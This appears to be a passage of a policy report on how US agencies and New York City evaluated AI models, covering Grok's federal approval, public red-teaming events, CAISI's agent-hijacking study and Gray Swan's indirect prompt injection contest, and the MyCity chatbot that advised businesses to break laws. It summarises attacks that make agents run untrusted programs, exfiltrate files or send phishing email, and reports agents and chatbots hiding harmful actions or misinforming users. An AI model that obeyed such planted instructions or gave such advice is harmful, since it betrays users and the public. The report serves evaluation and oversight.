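| People who reviewed Grok in government settings | Shortly before the article | More susceptible than other models to data poisoning, in which false or biased material corrupts a system's data | The Journal reports no action |

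The NSA's review is weak evidence about the product that GSA sold, because it took place eight months before xAI released Grok 4. The reported reasons for Johnson's departure also come from other people. Asked for comment, he pointed to a post praising his team and mentioning "impossible situations". The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department was "excited" to have xAI on board and would soon put Grok on GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified work. He did not address the concerns in that statement. Other officials saw a use for the model's compliance. According to the Journal's sources, Grok was good at imitating an adversary, which helps in war games.

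Four days before the Journal's article, Axios reported an agreement to let the Pentagon use Grok in classified systems. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 15 March to ask whether the department had made xAI fix the problems that GSA and the NSA had found. She also asked whether the department had put Grok through the test and evaluation process it normally uses for other purchases. By May, xAI was one of seven companies deploying AI on the department's classified networks.

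### The agreement between GSA and CAISI

On 18 March 2026 GSA and the federal testing centre at NIST, then still called CAISI, announced a memorandum of understanding on USAi. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), the centre will help GSA and other agencies develop ways to evaluate performance, security and functionality within "real-world user workflows". It also promises guidelines for testing before deployment and tools for measuring performance afterwards. GSA says CAISI will help it choose and interpret benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and the two agencies will write checklists for others to use.

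This would fill a gap in the method Whitman described. His three conditions show how a model responds to different instructions, but a benefits office also needs to know how it handles the office's documents and ordinary questions. The agreement has no announced deadline, no commitment to publish scores and no rule on what happens when a model does badly. It is unclear what the agreement has produced since. In May the Commerce Department announced separate agreements to test models from xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Officials wanted to understand the security implications of new models before the models reached the market.

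Agencies now have more reason to rely on GSA's judgement. FedScoop's *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* reported that GSA began charging for USAi in September 2026, with a platform fee plus the cost of use. Ryan Palmer, GSA's architecture lead for AI, then argued that the service was worth paying for because GSA does the "boring" work of acquisition and testing. He said in a webinar, covered in FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?*, that agency teams "can just rapidly turn the key".

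### How much the government uses Grok

Federal agencies have hardly used Grok outside the Pentagon. Reuters (*Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story*, 2026) found more than 400 examples that name a vendor in OMB's 2025 inventory of AI uses. Three involved Grok, compared with 234 for OpenAI's models (including Microsoft's Copilot), 33 for Google's products and 26 for Anthropic's Claude. The three Grok entries describe limited tests or pilots at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, part of the Energy Department, and at the Election Assistance Commission, a small agency that helps states run elections. Reuters also found low-level use, such as first drafts and social media posts, at the Office of Personnel Management and the Department of Health and Human Services.

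These counts are imprecise because many agencies left the vendor's name blank and agencies differ in what they count as a use. The inventory also excludes the Pentagon and covers 2025, when the 42-cent offer ran for only about three months. Later evidence also suggests that agencies made little use of Grok, however. In April 2026 xAI lost a bid to build a product for the Department of Veterans Affairs because the chatbot did not meet the department's requirements, according to one unnamed person. The Agriculture Department was sponsoring xAI's application for FedRAMP's High authorisation, for sensitive government work, but three of its technology staff told Reuters they knew of no use of Grok there.

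Vineet Jain, the head of a business software company, told Reuters that the low uptake suggested Grok lacked the security that federal work requires. That inference is weak, because agencies may prefer tools their staff already use, and a Pentagon source blamed quality, saying that Grok was "just not the best model out there".

xAI gained a more visible federal role on 29 September 2026, when America.gov opened with Grok as one of its two models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok is now powering America.gov, the U.S. government's new AI hub* (2026), an item on an investment site, called Grok "the engine behind" the portal on the strength of a post that Musk had shared. That overstates its part, but members of the public now use Grok through a government website. GSA's tests in 2025 covered the model, so they could not show how the finished portal behaves with its own instructions and sources.

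The 42-cent Grok offer runs until March 2027. GSA has already replaced its $1 OpenAI deal with discounted usage-based pricing until the end of 2028, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. Renewing the Grok offer would give GSA a chance to test the version xAI is selling at that time.

### The argument for suspension

Calls to suspend Grok began soon after the deal. In October 2025 an article in Tech Policy Press urged OMB to halt use of Grok and release the red-teaming results behind GSA's decision. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, made the fullest legal case for suspension in early 2026, after Grok had generated sexualised images of women and children. Warren cites an estimate of more than three million sexual images, including over 23,000 of children.

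Branch argues in *The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment* that executive orders, OMB memoranda and purchasing rules already form a working body of law that requires agencies to reassess an approval when new evidence appears. The evidence was strong. More than thirty organisations had warned the White House about Grok's safeguards months earlier, and California's attorney general had ordered xAI to stop the creation of such images. Branch considers the company's assurances insufficient because testers could still get round its fixes. A suspension would need no new legislation, could be lifted after a review, and would not presuppose wrongdoing.

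Branch is right that agencies may suspend a product, but overstates in calling this an obligation. OMB requires agencies to stop non-compliant uses only when the AI is high-impact, and drafting social media posts is unlikely to qualify. In December 2025 OMB issued another memorandum, on buying unbiased AI, but Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, finds that it lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to little scrutiny. The Grok deal was already three months old when the memorandum was issued. In July 2026 Public Citizen was still trying to find out whether OMB had ever ruled on Grok, through a Freedom of Information Act request it published as *FOIA Request Seeks OMB Records on Grok AI’s Use* (2026).

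Branch answers three objections to a suspension, including that it would hold back American innovation and that it would punish a company for its politics. On innovation, Reuters' figures support Branch because civilian agencies would lose very little, though for the same reason they would gain little protection. On politics, Branch replies that purchasing decisions assess risk and reliability. That is true in principle, but the administration had also barred Claude during a dispute with Anthropic over military use, so vendors have grounds to suspect political motives. Published test results would be a better defence against that suspicion than an assurance of neutrality.

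The third objection is that every language model has flaws. Branch answers that failures elsewhere do not excuse this one. But buyers have to compare products, and a stronger reply for Branch is that the NSA reportedly found problems in Grok that it did not find in other models. Nobody outside government can check this without the scores.

The images came from xAI's consumer products, while GSA sold agencies two reasoning models. The scandal is therefore good evidence of how carefully xAI handles safeguards, but weaker evidence of how a text assistant would behave in a federal office. GSA's reported finding of unsafe compliance is more relevant to the models agencies bought.

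### Whether testers can block a sale

GSA decides which models appear on USAi and which stay on the schedule. According to the Journal, safety concerns kept Grok off USAi, while Gruenbaum kept it on the schedule. An agency could therefore buy Grok for 42 cents but could not try it on USAi. The testers' findings seem to have strongly influenced the USAi decision but served only as advice for the schedule decision.

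There is a good case for a veto. The acquisition service exists to make deals, and Gruenbaum had publicly called widespread access to advanced models "essential". If GSA's sales officials can set aside an adverse finding, and agencies accept Palmer's invitation to leave the testing to GSA, the finding may never reach anyone who would act on it.

A veto also has drawbacks. GSA tests a model before it knows how the model will be used, and a ban based on hate speech would also deny Grok to the war-gamers who want a convincing enemy. Since there are no accepted pass marks, the veto would rest on a few officials' judgement. Those officials would come under pressure from vendors and the White House, which had removed CAISI's new head after four days. The officials could also use the veto against a company the administration disliked.

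GSA could instead block a sale after an adverse finding unless a named official overrides the finding in writing, and show buyers both the finding and the override. This would go further than OMB's arrangement for high-impact AI, where the reviewer's comments stay in the agency's file. If the problems come from unguarded configurations, GSA could also sell the model only with a tested system prompt and filters, and repeat the tests whenever the vendor changes the model.

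Disclosing test results would by itself help small buyers. The Election Assistance Commission told Reuters in May 2026 that its own evaluation of Grok was "ongoing", eight months after GSA had finished the evaluation that supported the sale. GSA already shows agency administrators its results for the models on USAi. It could do the same for every model on the schedule, although it would have to keep some attack prompts secret so that vendors could not train their models to pass.

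## Red-team exercises on military medical chatbots, commercial AI products and AI agents

GSA's own staff red-teamed Grok, and the results stayed inside government. Other federal bodies have recruited outsiders, including military doctors, members of the public and British government specialists. Such exercises grew out of events at DEF CON, an annual hacker conference. In 2023, with White House backing, visitors there looked for single prompts that would make several language models misbehave. A year later, the organisers gave everyone the same model and software tool and concentrated on how to report the model's flaws, according to *Revisiting AI Red Teaming*, an article from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

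### Military clinicians and medical chatbots

In autumn 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office worked with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises AI evaluations, to test how language models might behave in military medicine. More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts took part, from the armed services, the military's medical university and the Defense Health Agency, which runs military hospitals. They tried using models to summarise clinical notes and to give medical advice as a chatbot.

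The participants were volunteers. An earlier round, in spring 2024, had offered a cash bounty, according to a Pentagon release reposted by the contracting-news site OrangeSlices AI as *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. In the medical round, the organisers told participants to use realistic but fictional cases, so that no patient's records reached the models. They also hid the names of the three models from participants to prevent bias. DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare’* (2025) reported that a spokesperson declined to name them afterwards. Defense Health Agency's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025) describes them only as three of the most popular.

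The participants recorded more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases. The spokesperson said some concerned demographics but gave no examples. A clinician can look for such bias by describing the same chest pain in a 50-year-old man and a 50-year-old woman. If the chatbot sends the man to the emergency room and tells the woman to rest, the error could be fatal. Clinicians are well suited to this testing because it requires medical judgement but no programming.

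The 800 findings cannot be converted into a failure rate because the Pentagon did not publish the number of conversations. If each of the 200 participants held ten conversations, 40 per cent of conversations produced a finding, but if each held a hundred, 4 per cent did. Some findings may also be duplicates or may not hold up when checked. The exercise compared three models, but the Pentagon did not reveal which did best.

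Both uses were still prospective, so no purchase depended on the result. The office promised sets of benchmark questions for judging future vendors and a playbook for other parts of the department that want to run their own exercises. Officials said they would follow the risk rules in a recent White House memo on AI in national security if it covered the two uses.

Between 31 October and 11 December 2025, the Defense Health Agency piloted a related tool that records appointments and drafts the clinical notes. It then introduced the tool in military hospitals and clinics worldwide during 2026, citing the pilot's success, according to the agency's *Ambient listening to support warfighters* (2026). It is unclear whether anyone tested the tool against the 2024 benchmarks. If nobody did, the clinicians' work had little effect on it.

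### The NIST exercise whose report never appeared

Humane Intelligence also worked with NIST that autumn, on a pilot for the institute's programme on assessing the risks and impacts of AI. The pilot tested AI tools for office work. In an online qualifying round, participants worked through set scenarios, trying to produce as many "violative outcomes" as they could, according to Axios' *Government-backed program recruiting a team to stress-test AI* (2024). Any adult US resident could enter, and 457 people enrolled. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a paper on public red-teaming, describes the format as capture-the-flag, a contest in which players score by reaching defined targets. The paper names NIST in the heading of its section on the exercise, but the section's text calls the partner "a prominent national metrology institution".

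The online round ran until 9 October 2024, according to *Red Teaming*, a participant's blog post. People who passed could go on to a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, later that month. About 40 researchers spent two days there attacking four products, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which draws on reporting by Wired. The products were Meta's language model Llama, Anote's platform for building AI models, Synthesia's video avatar generator, and a security product from Robust Intelligence, which now belongs to Cisco. Company representatives attended. The teams classified their findings using AI 600-1, NIST's guide to the risks of generative AI.

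Participants found 139 new ways around the safeguards of four products. Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups when participants asked in certain languages other than English. Other systems disclosed personal data or gave advice on cyberattacks. Nobody can use the total to rank the products, since they do different jobs and one exists to protect other systems. Participants also found some of NIST's risk categories too vague to apply. This may have been the most useful result for NIST, since agencies rely on its guidance, and publishing it would not have helped any attacker.

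The same participant wrote in *unofficial publication* (2025) that the report, which documented the vulnerabilities and the exploits, was never published. The participant dates this to January 2025, the month Trump took office, and leaves readers to draw their own conclusions. People familiar with the matter told Wired, according to The Decoder, that NIST held the report back to avoid a clash with the incoming administration. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had already been "very difficult" under Biden. An anonymous participant suspected hostility to work on diversity, and another theory is that the government's attention had moved to weapons of mass destruction. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

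There is good evidence that a report existed and that NIST did not publish it. The motive is less certain, because the evidence for it comes from unnamed people and from timing, and the former employee's remark suggests that the change of government was only part of the cause. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI action plan called for this kind of red-teaming, so opposition to the method cannot be the explanation. But the plan also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework. The Arlington teams had tested whether the products would spread disinformation, among other things, so the report probably used terms that the new officials wanted to delete.

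NIST could not have taken any of the four products off the market. The companies had representatives in the room and could have fixed the products, but there is no public record of what they did.

### New attacks on an old benchmark

On 17 January 2025 CAISI, the federal testing centre then called the US AI Safety Institute, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a study of how easily an attacker could hijack an AI agent. CAISI staff used AgentDojo, a test framework from the Swiss university ETH Zurich that simulates office software, travel booking, workplace chat and banking. In each scenario a user gives the agent a legitimate task, and the agent then encounters hidden instructions to do something else. The attack succeeds if the agent carries them out.

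The staff spent several days fixing and extending the framework. They added attacks that tried to make the agent run a program from an untrusted source, send all the user's cloud files to a stranger, or write phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. The agents ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the best models at resisting such attacks.

The strongest of the framework's ready-made attacks succeeded against the model in only 11 per cent of cases. The staff and specialists from the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of user tasks and measured them on tasks they had set aside, so that an attack could not score well just by fitting the examples its writers had seen. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81 per cent of cases. The new attacks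 also worked in the three simulated settings they were not designed for.

The model was the same in both measurements, so the 11 per cent mostly reflected its resistance to known attacks. An agency that buys an agent based on a public benchmark score risks overrating it in the same way.

The centre's staff also warned against relying on average success rates. The mean for five of the malicious tasks was 57 per cent, but the tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The theft succeeded less often than most but would do far more damage. Running a malicious program was both dangerous and likely to succeed. An agency would do better to rank its agent's possible failures by harm and test the worst ones separately.

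### Public competitions on AI agents

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and the evidence on newer ones comes mainly from competitions run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. In one contest, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), participants competed online for cash, and one got an assistant to open and disclose another patient's medical records. A later three-week contest, held in late 2025, covered only agent hijacking, which its organisers call indirect prompt injection. The UK institute and several AI companies sponsored it, and CAISI helped with the analysis.

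*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models for $40,000 in prizes. In 18 of the 41 scenarios the agent used tools for purposes such as shopping or healthcare, in 15 it wrote software, and in 8 it operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard. The attacker controlled one email, file or web page. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the reply out of ten. Participants saw the models under random false names, so reputation did not influence which ones they attacked.

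Attackers succeeded against every model, with 8,648 successful attacks in total. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was 4.8 per cent in scenarios where the agent used tools and 2.5 per cent in coding scenarios. General ability was a poor predictor of security. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2 scored about the same on a test of difficult science questions, but attackers succeeded against Gemini nearly twice as often.

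These rates don't predict how often real attacks will succeed. Participants saw the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, while a criminal would have to find this out first. But they had only one turn with the agent and could not adapt to its reply. Dziemian and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn.

Gray Swan now repeats the contest because attacks and models change quickly. It held further rounds in early 2026 and in April, June, July and August, with the renamed US centre as a partner, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week bug bounty against production agents, including the software around the model, which are closer to what an agency buys than a simulation is.

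The US centre, CAISI, benefits mainly from the data. According to its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, it receives the participants' attack strategies and will use them to improve its own measurements. It also recommends comparative results of this kind to organisations choosing a model for agents, though it cannot make an agency act on them.

### What a test result can show

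If a hospital asks a chatbot 300 questions and gets no dangerous answers, the true failure rate may be zero, but a chatbot that fails on 1 per cent of questions would also give no dangerous answers about one time in twenty (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1 per cent, which would mean 1,000 dangerous answers over 100,000 questions.

If no test fails, dividing three by the number of tests gives a rough upper bound on the failure rate. To bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000, the hospital would need about 30,000 safe answers in a row. At a minute each, a clinician would need 500 hours to read them. Even then, the bound holds only if the test questions are a random sample of what patients will ask. A test of 300 English questions might not reveal how the chatbot answers in Spanish, and Llama's behaviour in Arlington shows that the language can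 matter.

Testing each attack only once can make a system look much safer than it is, because an attacker can keep trying. If an attack works 5 per cent of the time and each try is independent, the chance that it works at least once in 20 tries is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent.

Tries are often not independent, however. When CAISI staff repeated five malicious tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent. If every try had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded. Some attacks must therefore have failed almost every time, while others nearly always worked. In the extreme case, an attack with an average success rate of 5 per cent works every time on one agent in twenty and never on the rest, so repeating it doesn't help the attacker. Testers can find out whether repetition helps only by repeating each attack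 on each task and reporting the results separately.

The competition's 0.5 per cent rate for Claude Opus 4.5 counts every attempt, including early drafts, so it mainly measures how hard it is to find a working attack. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on Claude and GPT models, each against the model it had first broken, at least half worked again. At least one participant succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

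Large numbers of attempts can also give a false impression of precision. For agents that use tools, the 95 per cent interval runs only from 4.68 to 4.96 per cent. This interval assumes that the attempts were independent, but a small number of skilled participants achieved many of the successes and often reused their own attacks. A contest with different people could produce a figure well outside the interval.

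### NIST's proof about guardrails

At least one attacker succeeded against every model in these tests. Apostol Vassilev, a NIST specialist in attacks on machine learning, argues that even better guardrails could not stop every attack. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) extends Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth. Vassilev's article appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in 2026, and NIST's announcement that June quoted him as saying that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts".

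The proof treats a guardrail as a checker, a program that verifies claims about forbidden prompts. Vassilev considers the claim that no program of n bits or fewer can produce a certain prompt. This must be true of some forbidden prompts, because there are infinitely many of them (anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless words) but only finitely many programs that short. Suppose the checker could prove the claim for one of these prompts. Then a simple program could search through all prompts and proofs until it found such a prompt, and print it. That program needs only a fixed number of bits plus enough to write down n, so for a large n it is far shorter than n bits. It would then have printed a prompt that no program that short can produce, which is a contradiction. So for a large n the checker can't prove the claim for any prompt, even though the claim is true of some.

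Vassilev concludes from this that some forbidden prompts will get past any policy. That step is weaker than the mathematics before it, because the unprovable claim is about the length of programs and leaves open whether the checker would recognise the prompt as forbidden. A filter that blocked every message would be useless, but it would let no attack through. The conclusion is much more plausible for a filter that must also accept ordinary people's messages, and Vassilev supports it with a separate point about language. A question about how people break the encryption that banks use could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief, and a finite set of rules has to sort an unlimited number of such sentences.

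Real systems limit the length of prompts, so in principle someone could test every possible prompt. Vassilev gives a second version of the theorem for this case and notes that Earth does not have enough resources to test them all.

The proof does not show how often guardrails fail or how long an attacker must search. Vassilev notes that it gives attackers no method for bypassing guardrails, and he advises operators to keep looking for new adversarial prompts and to update their rules to cover them. For an agency choosing between products, the gap between 0.5 and 8.5 per cent is more useful than knowing that neither figure can be guaranteed to reach zero. But the proof is a reason to distrust any vendor who promises a system that nobody can jailbreak, and any contract that treats one test before launch as final.

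### Volunteers, experts and automated attacks

Outside volunteers are cheap. The $40,000 in prizes came to about 15 cents per attempt, or less than $5 per successful attack, not counting the cost of the platform, the models and the organisers' time. A crowd also brings in people no agency would have thought of hiring. In Gray Swan's data, one participant produced a group of 63 near-identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

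Volunteers choose their own targets, however, and prize money encourages them to pick the easiest ones, so some of an agency's concerns may go untested. Testers' independence also varies. The Pentagon's clinicians had no stake in any vendor, but they worked for the organisation that might buy the product. Gray Swan's sponsors included companies whose models were in the contest, which is one reason the false names mattered.

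Experts cost more per person, but an agency can bind them to secrecy and give them access to its system prompt, logs and working tools. The rise from 11 to 81 per cent shows what specialists can achieve when they study one model. Government staff did that work, however, and a contractor who depends on the vendor for access or future work has a reason to test less rigorously. NIST asked for advice on outside testing after Biden's executive order of October 2023, and *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, from the policy institute IAPS, recommended that testers have enough access, independence, expertise and resources. Access can conflict with independence, because the company that grants access can attach terms to it. An agency can avoid most of this problem by paying the testers itself and writing their access into the vendor's contract.

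Automated testing can cover far more ground than either group, and an agency can repeat it after every update, but it still depends on the people who set it up. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave one attacking model 45 versions of its instructions, based on texts from real exercises, and used it to launch 22,500 attacks on five models. With everything else held constant, the wording significantly affected the success rate. Instructions that named a broad kind of harm, or a very specific one, worked better than those in between. Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm, and less often when they defined harm explicitly. Two agencies could therefore run the same software against the same chatbot and reach different conclusions because they worded their instructions differently.

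Feffer and colleagues also reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 190 of them automated, and found that instructions varied in thirteen respects, from length to the tester's role. They call results published without the instructions "uninterpretable". That is too strong when every model faced the same conditions, as in Gray Swan's contest, because the models can still be compared, but it is a fair criticism of the Pentagon's 800 findings. Feffer and colleagues' simulations used AI attackers, so they don't show how strongly the wording of instructions would affect human volunteers.

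A hospital that wants to buy a note-writing tool could first have clinicians test it, since they will notice if a summary omits an allergy. Automated tests could then repeat the clinicians' cases whenever the vendor changes the model. Red-team experts would be worth their fee once the tool could alter records or send messages, because an outsider would then have something to gain by hijacking it.

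### Publishing findings without helping attackers

The case for secrecy is strongest for the exact text of a working attack. In tests by Dziemian and colleagues, attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5 also worked against the other models at rates between 44 and 81 per cent, but none of the attacks that broke the Chinese model Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An attack on the strongest model is therefore the most dangerous to publish, because it also threatens users of other models.

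Gray Swan published only its test software and 95 attacks on Qwen that had failed against every closed model. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, and the British and American institutes received the whole dataset. Other researchers can ask Gray Swan to run its full set of attacks for them. This is a sensible compromise, but attacks that worked on Qwen also did well against other weak models. A county that runs a free open model to save money is therefore more exposed than a federal agency with an expensive closed one.

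Secrecy is harder to justify for the names of models, the number of attempts, the types of failure and the test conditions. The Pentagon said it had masked the three models to prevent bias during the evaluation, but that reason no longer applied once the evaluation ended. Hospitals outside the military were buying similar tools and could have used the models' names. By contrast, *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* describes an event that seated a computer scientist and a clinician at every table. Its organisers created a dataset of the adversarial prompts, with notes on the replies, for other teams to reuse. A prompt that exposes a wrong dose is of little use to a criminal, but other hospitals can use it to test their own chatbots.

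Companies may be less willing to lend their products to public exercises if bad results will appear under their names. This is a serious objection for an event like NIST's, where the organisers could not compel anyone to take part. Delaying publication to give the vendor time to fix the fault, as is usual for ordinary software flaws, would partly answer it. An agency that is paying for a product can make publication a condition of the contract.

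If the questions in the Pentagon's planned benchmarks became public, vendors could train on them, and the same is true of GSA's attack prompts. But outsiders cannot check the quality of secret questions. The Pentagon could keep most of the questions private, release a sample and publish every vendor's score.

NIST reportedly withheld its report for reasons unrelated to the risk of helping attackers. It could have removed the exploits and published the rest, including the criticism of its own risk categories. If an agency commits before testing starts to publishing a summary by a fixed date, its officials have less room to bury an awkward result. The commitment also protects them from the suspicion that they buried one for political reasons, which NIST now faces from its own volunteers.

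## New York City's business chatbot

In September 2023 New York City put a chatbot online for people who ran or wanted to open a business. Six months later reporters asked it about tips, cash and rent, and its answers described illegal practices as legal. The reporters had no special access and used no tricks to get these answers. The city kept the chatbot running for another 22 months.

### Purpose, supplier and cost

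The chatbot was part of MyCity, a portal that Mayor Eric Adams announced in January 2022 as a "one-stop shop" for city services. The city's Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI) developed the chatbot on Microsoft's AI service, and the technology company Nuvalence worked on it with the Department of Small Business Services. According to the city, it drew on more than 2,000 official web pages. Allen (2024), in *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws*, reported that the city had promised business owners "actionable and trusted information". Adams presented the chatbot in October 2023, the same month he published an action plan for responsible AI in city government.

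Building the chatbot's foundations reportedly cost nearly $600,000, according to *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) by The Markup, a newsroom that investigates technology. The running costs are unclear. The whole MyCity programme had cost more than $100 million by October 2025.

Officials were proud of the chatbot. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) describes a recording of a March 2024 panel at which Kevin Kim, the small business commissioner, mentioned a lawsuit over an Air Canada chatbot's wrong answer about refunds. "That can't happen to government," he said. Rakesh Malhotra of Nuvalence praised Kim's team for always asking "How do we get to yes?" and for working through concerns without slowing down. That attitude helps a project launch, but someone also needs the authority to delay it.

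### Three answers and the actual rules

On 29 March 2024 The Markup's *NYC’s AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) reported the results of the newsroom's tests, which it had carried out with THE CITY, a local non-profit newsroom. Three of the answers concerned everyday questions:

| Question | Chatbot's answer | Actual rule |
|---|---|---|
| May an employer take a share of workers' tips? | Yes | No |
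| May a shop refuse cash? | Yes | No, under a city law of 2020 |
| May a landlord turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers? | Yes | No, except in rare circumstances |

The chatbot also failed to state the minimum wage. An owner who followed the chatbot's bad advice would have harmed a waiter, a customer or a tenant and risked a penalty. It is unclear whether any owner did so.

Wilkins quotes more of the answer about tips in *Fight City Hall*. The chatbot cited relevant information but drew the wrong conclusion from it, writing, "therefore, as an employer, you are allowed to take a portion" of the tips.

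Its answers to the same question also varied. A tenant lawyer asked whether New Yorkers can withhold rent if the landlord doesn't make repairs, and the chatbot answered "no". Reporters then asked the same question twice, word for word, and got two quite different replies. These reports don't establish the chatbot's overall error rate, because the reporters chose subjects where a mistake would matter.

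### From disclaimers to closure

Adams promised to fix the problems and left the chatbot online. The city relabelled it a "beta product" and warned users to check its answers and not to treat them as legal or professional advice. When The Markup asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes. Ingrid Lewis-Martin, the mayor's chief adviser, compared the chatbot to the early days of MapQuest, an online map service that improved with time. But mistaken legal advice can be harder to notice than wrong directions, because a shopkeeper who stops taking cash on its advice may learn of the mistake only from an inspector.

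The city later improved some answers and appeared to limit the questions the chatbot would take. In March 2025 it expanded the chatbot to include material from 311, the city's general information service. OTI told auditors that it had no plans to end the beta phase, which is normally a short trial.

The New York City Comptroller, the elected official who audits city agencies, published *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* on 30 December 2025. The report found that the chatbot still gave inconsistent answers. The auditors asked whether a restaurant could put its rubbish five feet from its property line. The chatbot first replied that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question.

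OTI claimed more than 95 per cent accuracy for the chatbot. The auditors objected that OTI had divided by a count of recorded prompts instead of the number of questions asked. They calculated accuracy at between 84.8 and 92.7 per cent for August 2025. OTI had also left out answers that it rated as having "room for improvement". Even at 95 per cent accuracy, the chatbot would have answered about 110 of the 2,200 questions people asked that July and August inaccurately.

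The two sides also disagreed about user feedback. Only 70 people rated an answer in those two months, and 50 of them were unhappy. The comptroller reported this as 71 per cent dissatisfaction, while OTI said that negative feedback was about 2.25 per cent of all responses. Both figures probably describe the same complaints, since 50 out of 2,200 is 2.3 per cent. Neither measures accuracy, because users who believe a wrong answer have no reason to complain.

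The comptroller recommended "AI red-teaming" to look for inaccurate and inconsistent answers. OTI rejected all seven of the comptroller's recommendations, saying of this one that it already did red-teaming. Its evidence was a one-page summary of a 2023 test, too brief to show whether the testers had checked for wrong answers. That page might have satisfied a law or contract that required only "red-teaming".

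The comptroller could not compel OTI to act. The new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, ended the chatbot as he faced a $12 billion budget gap. In January 2026 he called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. A member of his transition team had seen the newsrooms' reporting and suggested cutting the chatbot to save money. By 4 February the city had taken it down and posted a notice on its page that the beta test had ended.

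### A test before launch

The officials who enforce the housing, labour and consumer rules were best placed to write the questions, because they know the correct answers and the most common violations. Each agency could have supplied questions with the correct answer, the legal source and the name of someone responsible for keeping the answer up to date. The city would have needed the state's help with some questions, since the ban on taking workers' tips is state law.

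Each question also needs several wordings. The auditors got no useful reply to "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old", but got a detailed one when they wrote "5 year old kid". Even "NYC" and "nyc" produced different results. The comptroller noted that this could disadvantage people who have learning disabilities or speak English as a second language. A good set of questions would include some with clumsy wording, some in other languages and some that assume the wrong answer, such as "What share of the tips can I keep?"

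If the agencies chose 60 rules, wrote a question about each in five ways and put every version to the chatbot ten times, the test would produce 3,000 answers. Repetition matters because a single try can easily miss an intermittent fault. At a minute per answer, staff could mark them all in 50 hours, a small expense compared with $600,000.

The markers would need to separate kinds of failure, because telling a user that an illegal act is allowed is far worse than giving an incomplete answer with a link to the right page. The city might accept no answers of the first kind, require 95 per cent of the rest to be correct, and cap refusals of legitimate questions at 5 per cent. Without the cap, a chatbot could look safe by refusing every question. These thresholds are a matter of judgement, but the city should set them before anyone sees the results.

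New York already worked this way for speed. Its policy for public websites limits the average response time to three seconds and the 90th percentile, the time within which nine in ten responses arrive, to five seconds. OTI's quality assurance director and the project managers must approve the results before launch. In OTI's tests, the 90th percentile for the chatbot's answers to 311 questions was between 12.4 and 16.2 seconds. OTI argued that the chatbot fell under the looser limits for "complex transactions", which are 30 and 50 seconds. A pass mark for accuracy would be open to the same dispute unless the city decided beforehand which questions belonged in which category.

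If the chatbot failed its tests, the city could delay the launch or open it only for the subjects that passed. For questions about tips or vouchers, the chatbot could show the official text instead of generating an answer. The agency that enforces a rule should be able to veto answers about it, since OTI and its contractors had a reason to want the launch.

The city would have had to repeat the test after every change to the model, the system prompt or the source pages, because a fix can cause a new fault. In 2025 the chatbot turned away questions about rubbish collection, business licences and cash assistance, replying that it covered only New York City government topics. The limits that the city appeared to impose after the 2024 reports may have caused these refusals. A retest would have counted new refusals as well as corrected answers. Software can rerun all 3,000 questions, so staff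 would need to read only the answers that had changed in substance.

### Why a test of the model would have missed these faults

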